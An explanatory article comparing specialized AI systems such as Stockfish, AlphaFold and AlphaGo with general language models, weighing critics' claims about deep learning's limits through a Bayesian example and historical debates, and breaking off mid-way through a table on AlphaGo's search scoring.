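# Specialized AI systems, general models and the claimed limits of deep learning

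## What is a specialized system, and what were deep learning's limits said to be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do things people use intelligence for. Deep learning has been its dominant method since about 2012. In that time, researchers have built systems for a single purpose, such as AlphaGo for the board game Go and AlphaFold for predicting the shapes of proteins, and some of these systems did things people had long thought out of reach. Companies have also built general language models, the kind behind chatbots, which handle many tasks with one network. Both kinds of system bear on an old argument about what deep learning can and cannot do.

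### Networks, search and rules

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the pixels of a picture, enters as numbers and passes through layers that each transform the previous layer's output. The last layer's output is the answer. To train the network, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's answer is from the right one, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

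A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. After training on a very large amount of writing and code, it can answer questions, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by trial and error with a reward for success (reinforcement learning).

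Search is an older idea. A chess program that searches starts from the current position and generates the legal moves, then the replies to each, and so on, building a branching tree. It scores the positions at the tips and works back to find the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) lists the standard parts of such an engine, including a board representation, a move generator, an evaluation function that scores positions (at its simplest by adding up the value of the pieces), and the search itself. The search typically uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice of move.

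A symbolic engine is a program that derives conclusions by applying explicit rules that people wrote. For any triangle with two equal sides, a geometry engine can derive that the angles opposite them are equal, without any training. A hybrid system combines a neural network with search, a symbolic engine or a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a proof). One example is AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained a language model from scratch on millions of synthetic theorems and proofs, and used it to guide a symbolic engine at points with infinitely many possible next steps.

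### Specialization by degrees

A specialized system has training data, an architecture or a surrounding program built for one task or a narrow family of tasks. The architecture is what the network's layers compute and how they connect. The surrounding program is whatever runs outside the network, such as a search or a routine that picks the best of many answers. The form of input the system accepts tends to be specialized too. A general model learns from broad material, mostly text and code, and people use it for many tasks without rebuilding it for each. All four features can be more or less specialized, so generality is a matter of degree.

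Stockfish, the strongest chess engine that runs on ordinary processors, is extremely specialized in every respect. For version 19, released in September 2026, Stockfish's developers gave its network special inputs for pairs of pawns and trained it on hundreds of billions of chess positions, all scored by a network from another chess engine, Leela. Stockfish uses its network within a tree search that has many hand-designed shortcuts. It accepts chess positions and commands in a chess protocol, and if one is invalid, it prints an error and shuts down. Even so, the share of human chess knowledge in Stockfish has shrunk. Until 2020, programmers wrote its entire evaluation function by hand, and with version 16.1 the developers announced that they had removed the handcrafted part in favour of networks.

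AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that takes in that sequence and an alignment of related sequences, because the way proteins vary across evolution gives evidence about their shape. The team trained it on experimentally determined structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on the most confident of an earlier network's predictions for about 350,000 more sequences. They also built geometry into the architecture. The network keeps an entry for each pair of amino acids and updates the entries in triangles, because the distances between any three amino acids must be consistent with each other. Only a few steps happen outside the network. The system searches databases beforehand and runs a physical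 clean-up of the predicted structure afterwards, which doesn't change the measured accuracy. AlphaFold is therefore as specialized as Stockfish in its data and input, but its surrounding program is much less specialized.

A language model tuned for one contest is nearer the general end. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA describe a system built for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest of six problems worth 600 points. They fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model, on solutions that another language model had written to contest problems, and kept its basic architecture. The program around the model was specific to contests. For each problem, the model wrote 200 candidate solutions, and the program submitted ten dissimilar ones and gave the model their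 scores for the next round. This continued for five rounds, the last with 1,000 candidates, which used all 50 submissions the rules allow. The system scored 535.4 in an unofficial live run, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. The standard version of the program, without the adjustments for 2026, averaged 521.72 over five later runs.

Nemotron-3-Ultra before this tuning is the example of a general chat model here. It accepts any text, it was trained on broad data, and a tool for running code is useful for all its tasks. In single attempts, it scored 45.5% of the points on the 2025 problems. Fine-tuning for the 2026 contest raised that to 59.4%, though the compressed copy that the team ran live for speed scored 52.8%. An earlier version, trained on a weaker model's solutions, had reached 50.7%. Nemotron-3-Nano, a much smaller model in the same family, rose from 21.7% to 46.7% after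 longer training on that weaker model's solutions. The gain from special training seems to depend on how strong the general model already was and whose solutions it was trained on.

A system can also be specialized in some ways and not others. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a protein-folding network with specialized data and a specialized task but a general architecture. It was built from general-purpose transformer blocks, the standard parts of language models, with none of AlphaFold's triangle updates, and it was competitive with the best folding systems on standard tests. General models can also become more specialized. *Calpha* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners, describes a language model that gained a new skill from extra training on proteins but lost some generality. Its accuracy on a 350-question test of general knowledge and reasoning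 fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

### Three ways to match a specialist

A general model matches a specialist *unaided* when it reaches the specialist's level through its own output, without an outside program. For example, a chat model would match Stockfish unaided if it read the moves of a chess game and wrote replies as good as Stockfish's. The chat model in *RumiFold* (Lu and Bau, 2026) is a borderline case. It predicts protein structures from its own internal states, without an outside program, about as accurately as SimpleFold and similar dedicated systems, but Lu and Bau had to train it on folding first.

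A general model matches a specialized system *with its own code* when it does so by writing and running programs. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the problems of the 2024 IOI. o1-ioi, a language model with extra training for contests and an elaborate hand-made procedure for choosing submissions, scored 213 points. o3 had no such procedure and scored 395.64, above the gold-medal line of about 360. On hard-to-check problems, it often wrote a slow, simple program with reliable answers and checked its fast solution against them. OpenAI still used a simple selection step outside the model, drawing 1,024 solutions per problem from o3 and submitting the 50 that had taken the most computation.

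In the third case, matching *with the specialist's tools*, the general model runs specialized systems that others built, as when a chat model passes a position to Stockfish and reports the reply. Acher and Jézéquel's study includes both of the last two cases. They asked two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write chess engines in 17 programming languages. The agents produced 34 engines, the best of them rated between about 1900 and 2100 Elo, far below Stockfish. Most were the agents' own code, but a few called an existing chess library, which the researchers counted as cheating. The distinction is not always clear. The model in *Calpha* emits a marker that switches on a pretrained piece of SimpleFold, but that piece gets information about the protein only through the language model's internal states, so the language model does part of the work.

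Researchers measure how much a part of a system matters by running an ablation, in which they remove the part or replace it with something trivial and see how much performance drops. OpenAI estimated that o1-ioi would have averaged 156 points instead of 213 if it had submitted 50 solutions at random, which puts the value of its selection procedure at 57 points. Ablations can mislead when parts have overlapping functions. Jumper and colleagues used two kinds of triangle update in AlphaFold and found that a network with either one alone still produced high-accuracy structures, though using both worked better. Someone who removed only one could wrongly conclude that triangle updates hardly matter.

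### What the critics said

People have doubted neural networks for almost as long as the networks have existed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind had severe limits, and they doubted that more complex ones would do much better. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the networks of their day could not properly handle structure, such as a clause inside a clause. When deep learning took off in 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that it was only part of what intelligent machines would need, since it had no way to represent causes and no obvious way to draw logical inferences.

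Five years later he made the case at length. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a paper with the subtitle "A Critical Appraisal", lists ten concerns:

1. Deep learning needs a great deal of data. A person can learn a concept from one definition: told that a "schmister" is a sister between 10 and 21, anyone can say at once whether they have one.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. One system that played the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.
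3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure.
4. It has struggled with open-ended inference, where the answer to a question is not in the text.
5. It is opaque. Nobody can read off what millions of weights mean.
6. It combines poorly with prior knowledge. A network that predicts whether a tower of blocks will fall learns this from pixels, without Newton's laws.
7. It does not inherently distinguish causation from correlation.
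8. It presumes a stable world, and so suits Go better than politics or economics.
9. Its answers are good approximations that nobody can fully trust. Networks have mistaken a parking sign with stickers on it for a refrigerator and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because success in one setting guarantees little about the next.

"Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", Gary Marcus's 2018 paper, lists ten limits of deep learning. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so these were mostly statements about the state of the art. Marcus also granted that, given infinite data, networks could represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs. Most of his claims were much weaker than "no neural network could ever learn this".

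Marcus traced many of the ten limits to a single weakness, poor generalization beyond the training examples. He illustrated it with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers in binary. The networks handled unseen even numbers but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so nothing in training taught the networks to output a final 1. Marcus argued that larger networks still had this problem in 2018 and that deep learning had no general solution to it.

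He wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning machines as flexible as people. He saw no need to abandon it and compared it to a power screwdriver, which is useful in a workshop that also has hammers and pliers. The main supplement he proposed was symbol manipulation. He also proposed challenges that would show real progress, including a system that could watch any video and answer open questions about it, a robot that could assemble furniture from instructions, and a general game player. He specified in advance that a system that learned many games separately, with no transfer between them, would not meet the game-playing challenge.

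*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Marcus published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, criticized scaling, the idea that larger networks with more data would keep improving. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that this improvement followed regular "scaling laws". Marcus objected that these laws measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them, and that they were observed trends that could stop, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He cited early signs that size was helping less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each game, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. He again called for hybrids of symbolic methods and deep learning, and counted AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 among them.

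The title of Marcus's 2022 essay suggests a stronger claim than the text supports. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, and the philosopher Jacob Browning took Marcus to be saying that deep learning could make no further progress, and warned against mistaking "hurdles for walls". Marcus replied the same year in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, writing that deep learning "on its own is the wrong tool for certain jobs", such as reasoning and compositionality (building new meanings out of known parts). His opponents had made sweeping claims too. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything. In a later interview with *Communications of the ACM*, Marcus described the 2022 essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to general intelligence, and he still favoured combining language models with classical AI.

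Some of the most famous barriers that specialized systems broke were long-standing scientific problems rather than claimed limits of deep learning. Jumper and colleagues say protein structure prediction had been an open problem for more than 50 years, and Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, calls it a "half-century-old dream". The obstacles lay in physics and biology. Simulating the forces between atoms took too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins, and methods based on evolutionary relatives usually fell far short of experimental accuracy unless the structure of a close relative was already known. The problem predates modern deep learning by decades, and protein folding is not among Marcus's ten concerns. He does mention Go, two years after AlphaGo's best-known victory, as an example of the stable world in which he expected deep learning to work best.

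## When does one system's success refute a claim about deep learning?

People who argue about the statement "deep learning cannot do X" often mean different things by it. It can express at least four claims, and a specialized system's success affects each one differently.

### Four claims in one sentence

An *in-principle claim* is that no neural network can learn a given task at all. One network that learns the task refutes the claim, however narrow the network is and however much training it needed. But the refutation covers only what the network actually did. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. As François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Players well below champion level found ways to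 beat it reliably within days of its public release. OpenAI Five showed that a network can beat champions at a restricted version of Dota 2, but not that one can master the game.

A test's name can also exaggerate what a system did. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) noted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that machines had outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", partly by learning shortcuts. These are statistical patterns in the test material that lead to the right answer without the skill the test is named for. A high score on such a test doesn't refute the claim that no network can read with comprehension.

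Careful critics seldom claim that deep learning is incapable of a task in principle. By 2018 Marcus had granted that a network with infinite data could represent any finite mapping, and in 2019 Chollet wrote that deep learning models could reach any level of skill at any task if their training examples covered the possible situations densely enough. So a new specialized system that wins at another game contradicts neither of them.

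A *network-alone claim* is that no neural network can do the task without help from search, rules or a checker. A specialized system refutes it only if the network worked without that help. AlphaFold comes close to meeting this condition, since its network does nearly everything except the database search. AlphaGeometry does not meet it, because a symbolic engine carries out many of the deductions, so its success is consistent with the claim. Researchers use ablations to find out how much the network contributed, which varies greatly between systems.

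A claim about what a network can do alone also has to specify when help is ruled out. For example, a network might learn from a search program's moves and then play without any search. Its success would refute the claim that networks need search while they play, but not the claim that they need it during training.

A *general-model claim* is that no broadly trained model will do a particular task, so only a broadly trained model can refute it. At most, a specialized system's success makes the claim somewhat less likely, since it shows that a machine can do the task and perhaps that enough data exists to learn it. For a general model's success to refute the claim, the critic needs to have said whether the model may write a program to do the task or run a specialized system that someone else built.

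A *signature claim* is that whatever does the task must have general intelligence or understanding. Because this is a claim about the task, any system that does the task but clearly lacks general intelligence refutes it, whether or not the system uses a neural network. So one result can count in favor of deep learning and still disappoint people who hoped to use the task as a test of intelligence.

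### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on new evidence, gives the size of these effects. The revision depends on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose someone is 70% confident that general models will never do some task, and then a specialized system does it. Suppose also that the specialist's success had probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.9 if it were false. These probabilities differ because whatever would keep general models from ever doing the task, such as scarce data, might also hold back a specialist. In 100 such cases, the claim is true in 70, and a specialist succeeds in 0.6 × 70 = 42 of those. It is false in the other 30, and a specialist succeeds in 0.9 × 30 = 27 of those. The claim is therefore true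 in 42 of the 69 successes, so the person's confidence should fall from 70% to about 61%.

The same calculation works for the other claims. Each row of the table starts from 70% confidence.

| Claim | What happened | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-principle | A network learned the task | 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Network-alone | A network did the task without help | 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
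| Network-alone | A hybrid system did the task | 0.6 | 0.7 | about 67% |
| General-model | A specialist did the task | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 61% |
| Signature | A system without general intelligence did the task | 0 | 0.6 | 0% |

The zeros in the last column don't depend on the 70% or the 0.6. If a claim rules out an event and the event happens, confidence in the claim falls to zero, whatever its starting value. In practice, people may doubt that the event happened as described, for example if they suspect the network had help, and then some confidence in the claim remains.

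The result in the general-model row depends much more on the chosen numbers. Someone who thinks specialists rarely succeed at tasks that general models will never learn might replace 0.6 with 0.3, and confidence would fall to about 44%. Someone who thinks the two kinds of success are unrelated would use the same probability in both columns, and confidence would stay at 70%. Much of the disagreement over what AlphaGo or AlphaFold proved about AI in general is about which probabilities to use here.

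### Hofstadter's chess speculation

The best-known signature claim that a machine has tested is about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that some programs would eventually be able to beat anyone at chess, but that they would not be only chess programs. "They will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, as temperamental as people, and one of them might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", to step back from a task and look at it from outside. He expected that no program could beat everyone without this ability, and that a program with it would not stick to chess. He offered this as a personal opinion that might change.

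In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a chess computer that relied on search and hand-written knowledge, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Ernest Davis had written *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Kasparov won an earlier match in February 1996. He already considered the book's speculation that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could by then beat almost anyone, he wrote, but it could only produce excellent moves. It couldn't answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

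A signature claim has the form "if a machine does X, it has general intelligence". When a machine does X, we can either conclude that it has general intelligence or give up the claim. Choosing between them requires evidence beyond the success itself. With Deep Blue the choice was easy, because its builders knew how it worked and it could only play chess.

Davis also defended Hofstadter. He thought the book's real theme was the ability to move between a game and a higher-level view of it, and that Kasparov had used this ability to find Deep Blue's weaknesses and win the 1996 match. On this reading, Hofstadter was "profoundly right". Kasparov lost the next year, which removed that evidence, but Davis had allowed for this. He wrote that even if a later program withstood this kind of attack, a reasoner that could abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one that could not.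 That may be true, but it is a different claim, and chess results can no longer test it.

Hofstadter publicly gave up the claim. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted *New York Times* story about the 1996 match, quotes him: "I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realized that it didn't. Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

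In the same story, Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, said that Deep Blue did think. He defined thinking as recognition combined with selective search, and Deep Blue discarded useless moves without examining all of them. The philosopher John Searle answered that human intelligence requires consciousness, and that a computer beating people at chess mattered no more than a pocket calculator beating them at sums. So the claim that chess requires thinking is still true on Simon's definition and was never plausible on Searle's. Deep Blue could refute Hofstadter because he had made a more specific claim, that the winning program would be generally intelligent.

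### Chollet on buying skill

Chollet, then at Google, explained why so many signature claims fail. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, which they could also have used to learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore a sign of intelligence in people, but a machine may have acquired the skill without that general ability.

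According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill for a machine in two ways. One is to build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did. If an engineer studies one question from an IQ test and writes a program that solves it, the solution shows the engineer's intelligence, not the program's. The other is to supply training data. Chollet's example was a table that stores situations with the right action for each. Given a new situation, the system finds the most similar one in the table and repeats its action. It hardly generalizes, and more data doesn't improve its ability to generalize. Yet with enough data it could "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited examples, including any video game.

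Chollet concluded that skill at any single task does not demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He also criticized researchers who had expected chess to be informative about intelligence. The psychologist Allen Newell had written in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, which is true when people play it. Chollet observed that a player with those general abilities can learn chess, but that writing a chess program does not lead to those abilities.

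He wrote that the evidence in 2019 suggested deep learning models were like the lookup table, generalizing only to situations close to their training examples. The models would fall short where developers couldn't gather enough examples, and he cited a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for one network to learn to drive. He allowed that methods derived from deep learning might someday generalize better, but he thought researchers would have to show this by measuring generalization directly, not by using unlimited data to beat people at games.

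To do so, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a new rule from a few examples. The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* summarizes the test's history. The best models at first scored around 5%, while people solved nearly all the puzzles. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached about 80%. A harder version followed in early 2025, and models took about a year to approach human level on it. The third version appeared in March 2026. It requires the solver to explore small interactive worlds and work out the goal, and the best models that spring scored below 1%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on its standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

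These results count heavily against the empirical claim, since Chollet designed the test to detect the kind of generalization he thought deep learning lacked. They may not settle the matter, but only part of the doubt concerns the results themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contains the objection that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle might measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Chollet's argument about buying skill also applies to his own test, because a developer could generate huge numbers of practice puzzles. That would be harder for a new version with a different format, and models have caught up with each version faster than with the one before.

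His logical point holds regardless of these scores. If all we know about a machine is that it is very good at one task its developers prepared it for, we know little about what else it can do. The argument is weaker against a general model that does many tasks nobody prepared it for, because developers can only prepare a model for tasks they foresee.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin also used a similar argument against general models. He was responding to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), which argued that it does. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, Chen and colleagues agreed that a single superhuman skill, such as a pocket calculator's, proves little. But they thought that evidence accumulates over many tasks, as it does when we judge other people. Maudlin replied under the report that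 the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, he wrote, but not once many people have spent a long time making things that look like fruit. He also wrote that a big enough lookup table could produce any typed answer without being intelligent. The lookup table example shows that intelligent behaviour is possible without intelligence, but not how likely that is for a system that could not store all the answers.

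### Mitchell on first steps

Mitchell's argument is about the general-model claim. She listed four fallacies that lead people to expect too much of AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. She wrote that when a machine does something amazing in one area, people often assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI.

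The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, had called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. A monkey can climb higher and higher trees without ever getting there, because reaching the moon takes something other than climbing. Hubert Dreyfus thought AI lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

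In the worked example, Mitchell's view amounts to setting the two probabilities nearly equal. If narrow successes come from methods that don't lead to general ability, specialized systems will keep succeeding whether or not a general model ever does, so each success should barely change anyone's mind. She gave a reason to expect many such successes, which is that tasks people find hard, such as chess and Go, are often easier for machines than perception or conversation. Winning a hard game is therefore weaker evidence that a machine is near human ability than it seems.

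Her three examples have aged very differently. Deep Blue's methods did not lead to general AI, but GPT-3 was already a broadly trained model, and later language models built on the same approach now do a far wider range of tasks. In hindsight, "a step toward general intelligence" looks like a fair description of GPT-3. This suggests judging whether a success is a first step by whether its method carries over to other tasks without being rebuilt for each one. A chess search program fails this test, while a large language model largely passes it. Most specialized systems of the last decade fall in between, because they use common kinds of neural network inside programs that work for one task.

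Mitchell remained sceptical of simple interpretations of machine performance. In an interview introduced by Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and proposes adapting those psychologists use to study babies and animals.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI have long complained that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists more examples. Chess was supposed to need true intelligence until Deep Blue won. Then several AI scientists said the same of Winograd schemas, sentences in which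 the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, until a language model solved them. Next, people proposed art, new mathematical proofs and hard scientific problems. By 2024 machines could do some of each, but few people changed their minds. Skeptics objected that AlphaGeometry's proofs covered only one field and that AlphaFold was "just mechanical".

Alexander offered three explanations: it may be surprisingly easy to imitate intelligence without having it, people may be too vain to grant intelligence to machines, and all intelligence, including ours, may consist of parts that look unintelligent once someone understands them. He endorsed all three and suspected that the last mattered most. He also noticed that each advance tended to look like a mere trick on its own, but that all of them together made it look as if the critics kept changing their standards.

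Chollet replied that McCorduck had confused the process with its product, since the researchers who wrote the chess program showed intelligence and the program was only what they made. This is a good answer for a narrow system. A critic who thought that chess required general intelligence should conclude from Deep Blue's win that it doesn't. But this doesn't excuse the original mistake, or give anyone a reason to trust the critic's next claim that a task requires general intelligence.

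The complaint is more serious when a critic switches from one kind of claim to another. The claim that no network can learn a task implies that no network can do it alone, which in turn implies that no general model will do it unaided. The reverse doesn't hold, so each claim is weaker and safer than the one before it. A critic can start with "no network can do this", switch to "only with search" after a hybrid succeeds, and then to "only a specialist can" after a network succeeds alone, without ever admitting an error. Chen and colleagues had this pattern in mind when they wrote that "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" are not compelling scientific theories.

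Changing a claim can also improve it. *Summits and Goalposts* borrows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. Newton's programme was progressive because, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and an observer found Neptune there. Ptolemy's Earth-centred programme was degenerating because his followers kept adding circles to their model to fit planetary motions they had already seen, and predicted nothing new. In AI, the essay argues, a critic who revises a claim responsibly proposes a new test and says what would count as passing it, while one who is merely retreating explains away the last result.

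The easiest thing to check is whether the critic stated the narrower claim before the system succeeded. If so, the critic didn't retreat to it. Marcus, for example, was already calling for hybrid systems in 2018, so he wasn't retreating when he later counted AlphaFold 2 as one. Whether AlphaFold 2 supports his view is a separate question, which depends on what its network did without help.

Hofstadter's case is mixed. He admitted he had been wrong about chess, and in 2007 he said he would never have predicted that such a "rather boring" kind of program would beat the world champion. But in 1996 he shifted his claim to music and literature, which he said required a soul. He did say he would be disturbed if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level. He gave only a thin reason why these would resist shortcuts when chess had not, which was that chess lacks their emotional depth.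 Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster quoted in the same story, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or a tax form that doesn't trigger an audit.

Chollet's ARC tests meet the essay's standard, since each version is public and has a score that would count as success. But they also show a limit of the standard. The search for Neptune was progressive because the planet was there. Each version of ARC correctly identified something that models couldn't do at the time, and then models learned to do most of it, in less time with each version. This supports the claim that there were gaps, but undermines any claim that they came from deep learning itself.

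Forecasts with dates and probabilities are harder to retreat from than verbal claims. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Because the forecasters gave a date and a probability, anyone can see how wrong they were. Williams, who doubts that AI will transform the world within a few years, thinks responsible sceptics should not claim that AI can't do things it already does or is clearly on track to do.

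### When a general model fails where a specialist succeeds

A specialized network's success also helps to explain the failures of general models. If a chat model does badly at a task that a specialized network does well, the failure can't be due to a limit of neural networks in general. The cause must be among the differences between the two systems: the training data, the form of the input, the architecture, the amount of training on that task, or the program around the network.

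If a specialized system combines a neural network with other methods, its success doesn't show that a network can do the task alone. Stockfish, for example, uses search as well as a network. A chat model that loses to it might lack chess training or search, and we can't tell which from Stockfish's strength alone. That strength does show that bad chess isn't an inevitable result of using neural networks or computers.

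Experiments that change one thing at a time can narrow down why a general model trails a specialized one. Lu and Bau's chat model matched dedicated folding systems once it was trained on folding, so missing training was enough to explain the gap, and the general architecture was not an obstacle. If adding the specialist's data did not close the gap, that would suggest another cause, such as how the model reads its input.

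The comparison doesn't show whether a general model will ever close the gap through ordinary training. A company may never find it worthwhile to train a chat model on hundreds of billions of chess positions, or may find that doing so makes the model worse at other things, as happened in *Calpha*, where the model's general knowledge got worse. A claim about the limits of general models could then turn out true because the training isn't worthwhile, even though neural networks can do every part of the task.

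## How did game engines master chess and Go, and can language models match them?

The first machine to beat a world chess champion in a match used no neural network. Nearly twenty years later, a program that relied on neural networks beat a top Go player in a match. General language models began playing both games later still, and the best of them now play chess about as well as a strong club player, far below the level of the engines.

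### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, using the kind of search that the mathematician Claude Shannon had outlined for chess in 1950. It had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, which together examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. On a typical move it searched nearly every sequence of moves to a depth of about 12 turns, counting each player's turn separately, and it followed checks and captures much further. The chips scored the position at the end of each sequence by checking for about 8,000 features, such as an open file for a rook or a king with weak pawn cover, and adding up the weights of those they found. Engineers chose the features with a grandmaster's help and set most of the weights by hand.

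People supplied nearly all of Deep Blue's chess knowledge. Its victory refuted Hofstadter's claim about chess but was not evidence for or against neural networks.

### Why Go looked harder

The same approach failed at Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, so the number of possible move sequences grows much faster. Programmers also had no good evaluation function. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go every stone is alike, and the score depends on which groups will survive. That may become clear only a hundred moves later.

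Shortly after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. George Johnson, who wrote the story, added that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. From 2006 programs improved quickly with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end. By 2014 they could beat professionals who gave them a head start of several stones. Rémi Coulom, who had introduced the method, guessed that year that programs would need perhaps ten more years to win without a head start, but one did so 17 months later.

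These were predictions about computers in general, and none of them said that neural networks in particular would fail at Go.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London company that Google owned, built AlphaGo around two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a probability, and these probabilities guide the search toward promising moves. A *value network* estimates who will win from a position.

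DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to favour moves from games it won. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind then generated 30 million more self-play games and trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position in each, because neighbouring positions are nearly identical and share a result. An earlier value network, trained on whole games, had memorized the outcomes instead of learning to judge positions.

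During play, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations through thousands of *simulations*. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. In the version that later papers use, the score of a move *a* is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. N(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all moves in the position. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Here is an invented position with three legal moves after 16 simulations, with c set to 1.

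| Move | P | Simulations | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 4 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.2 × 4 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.10 |

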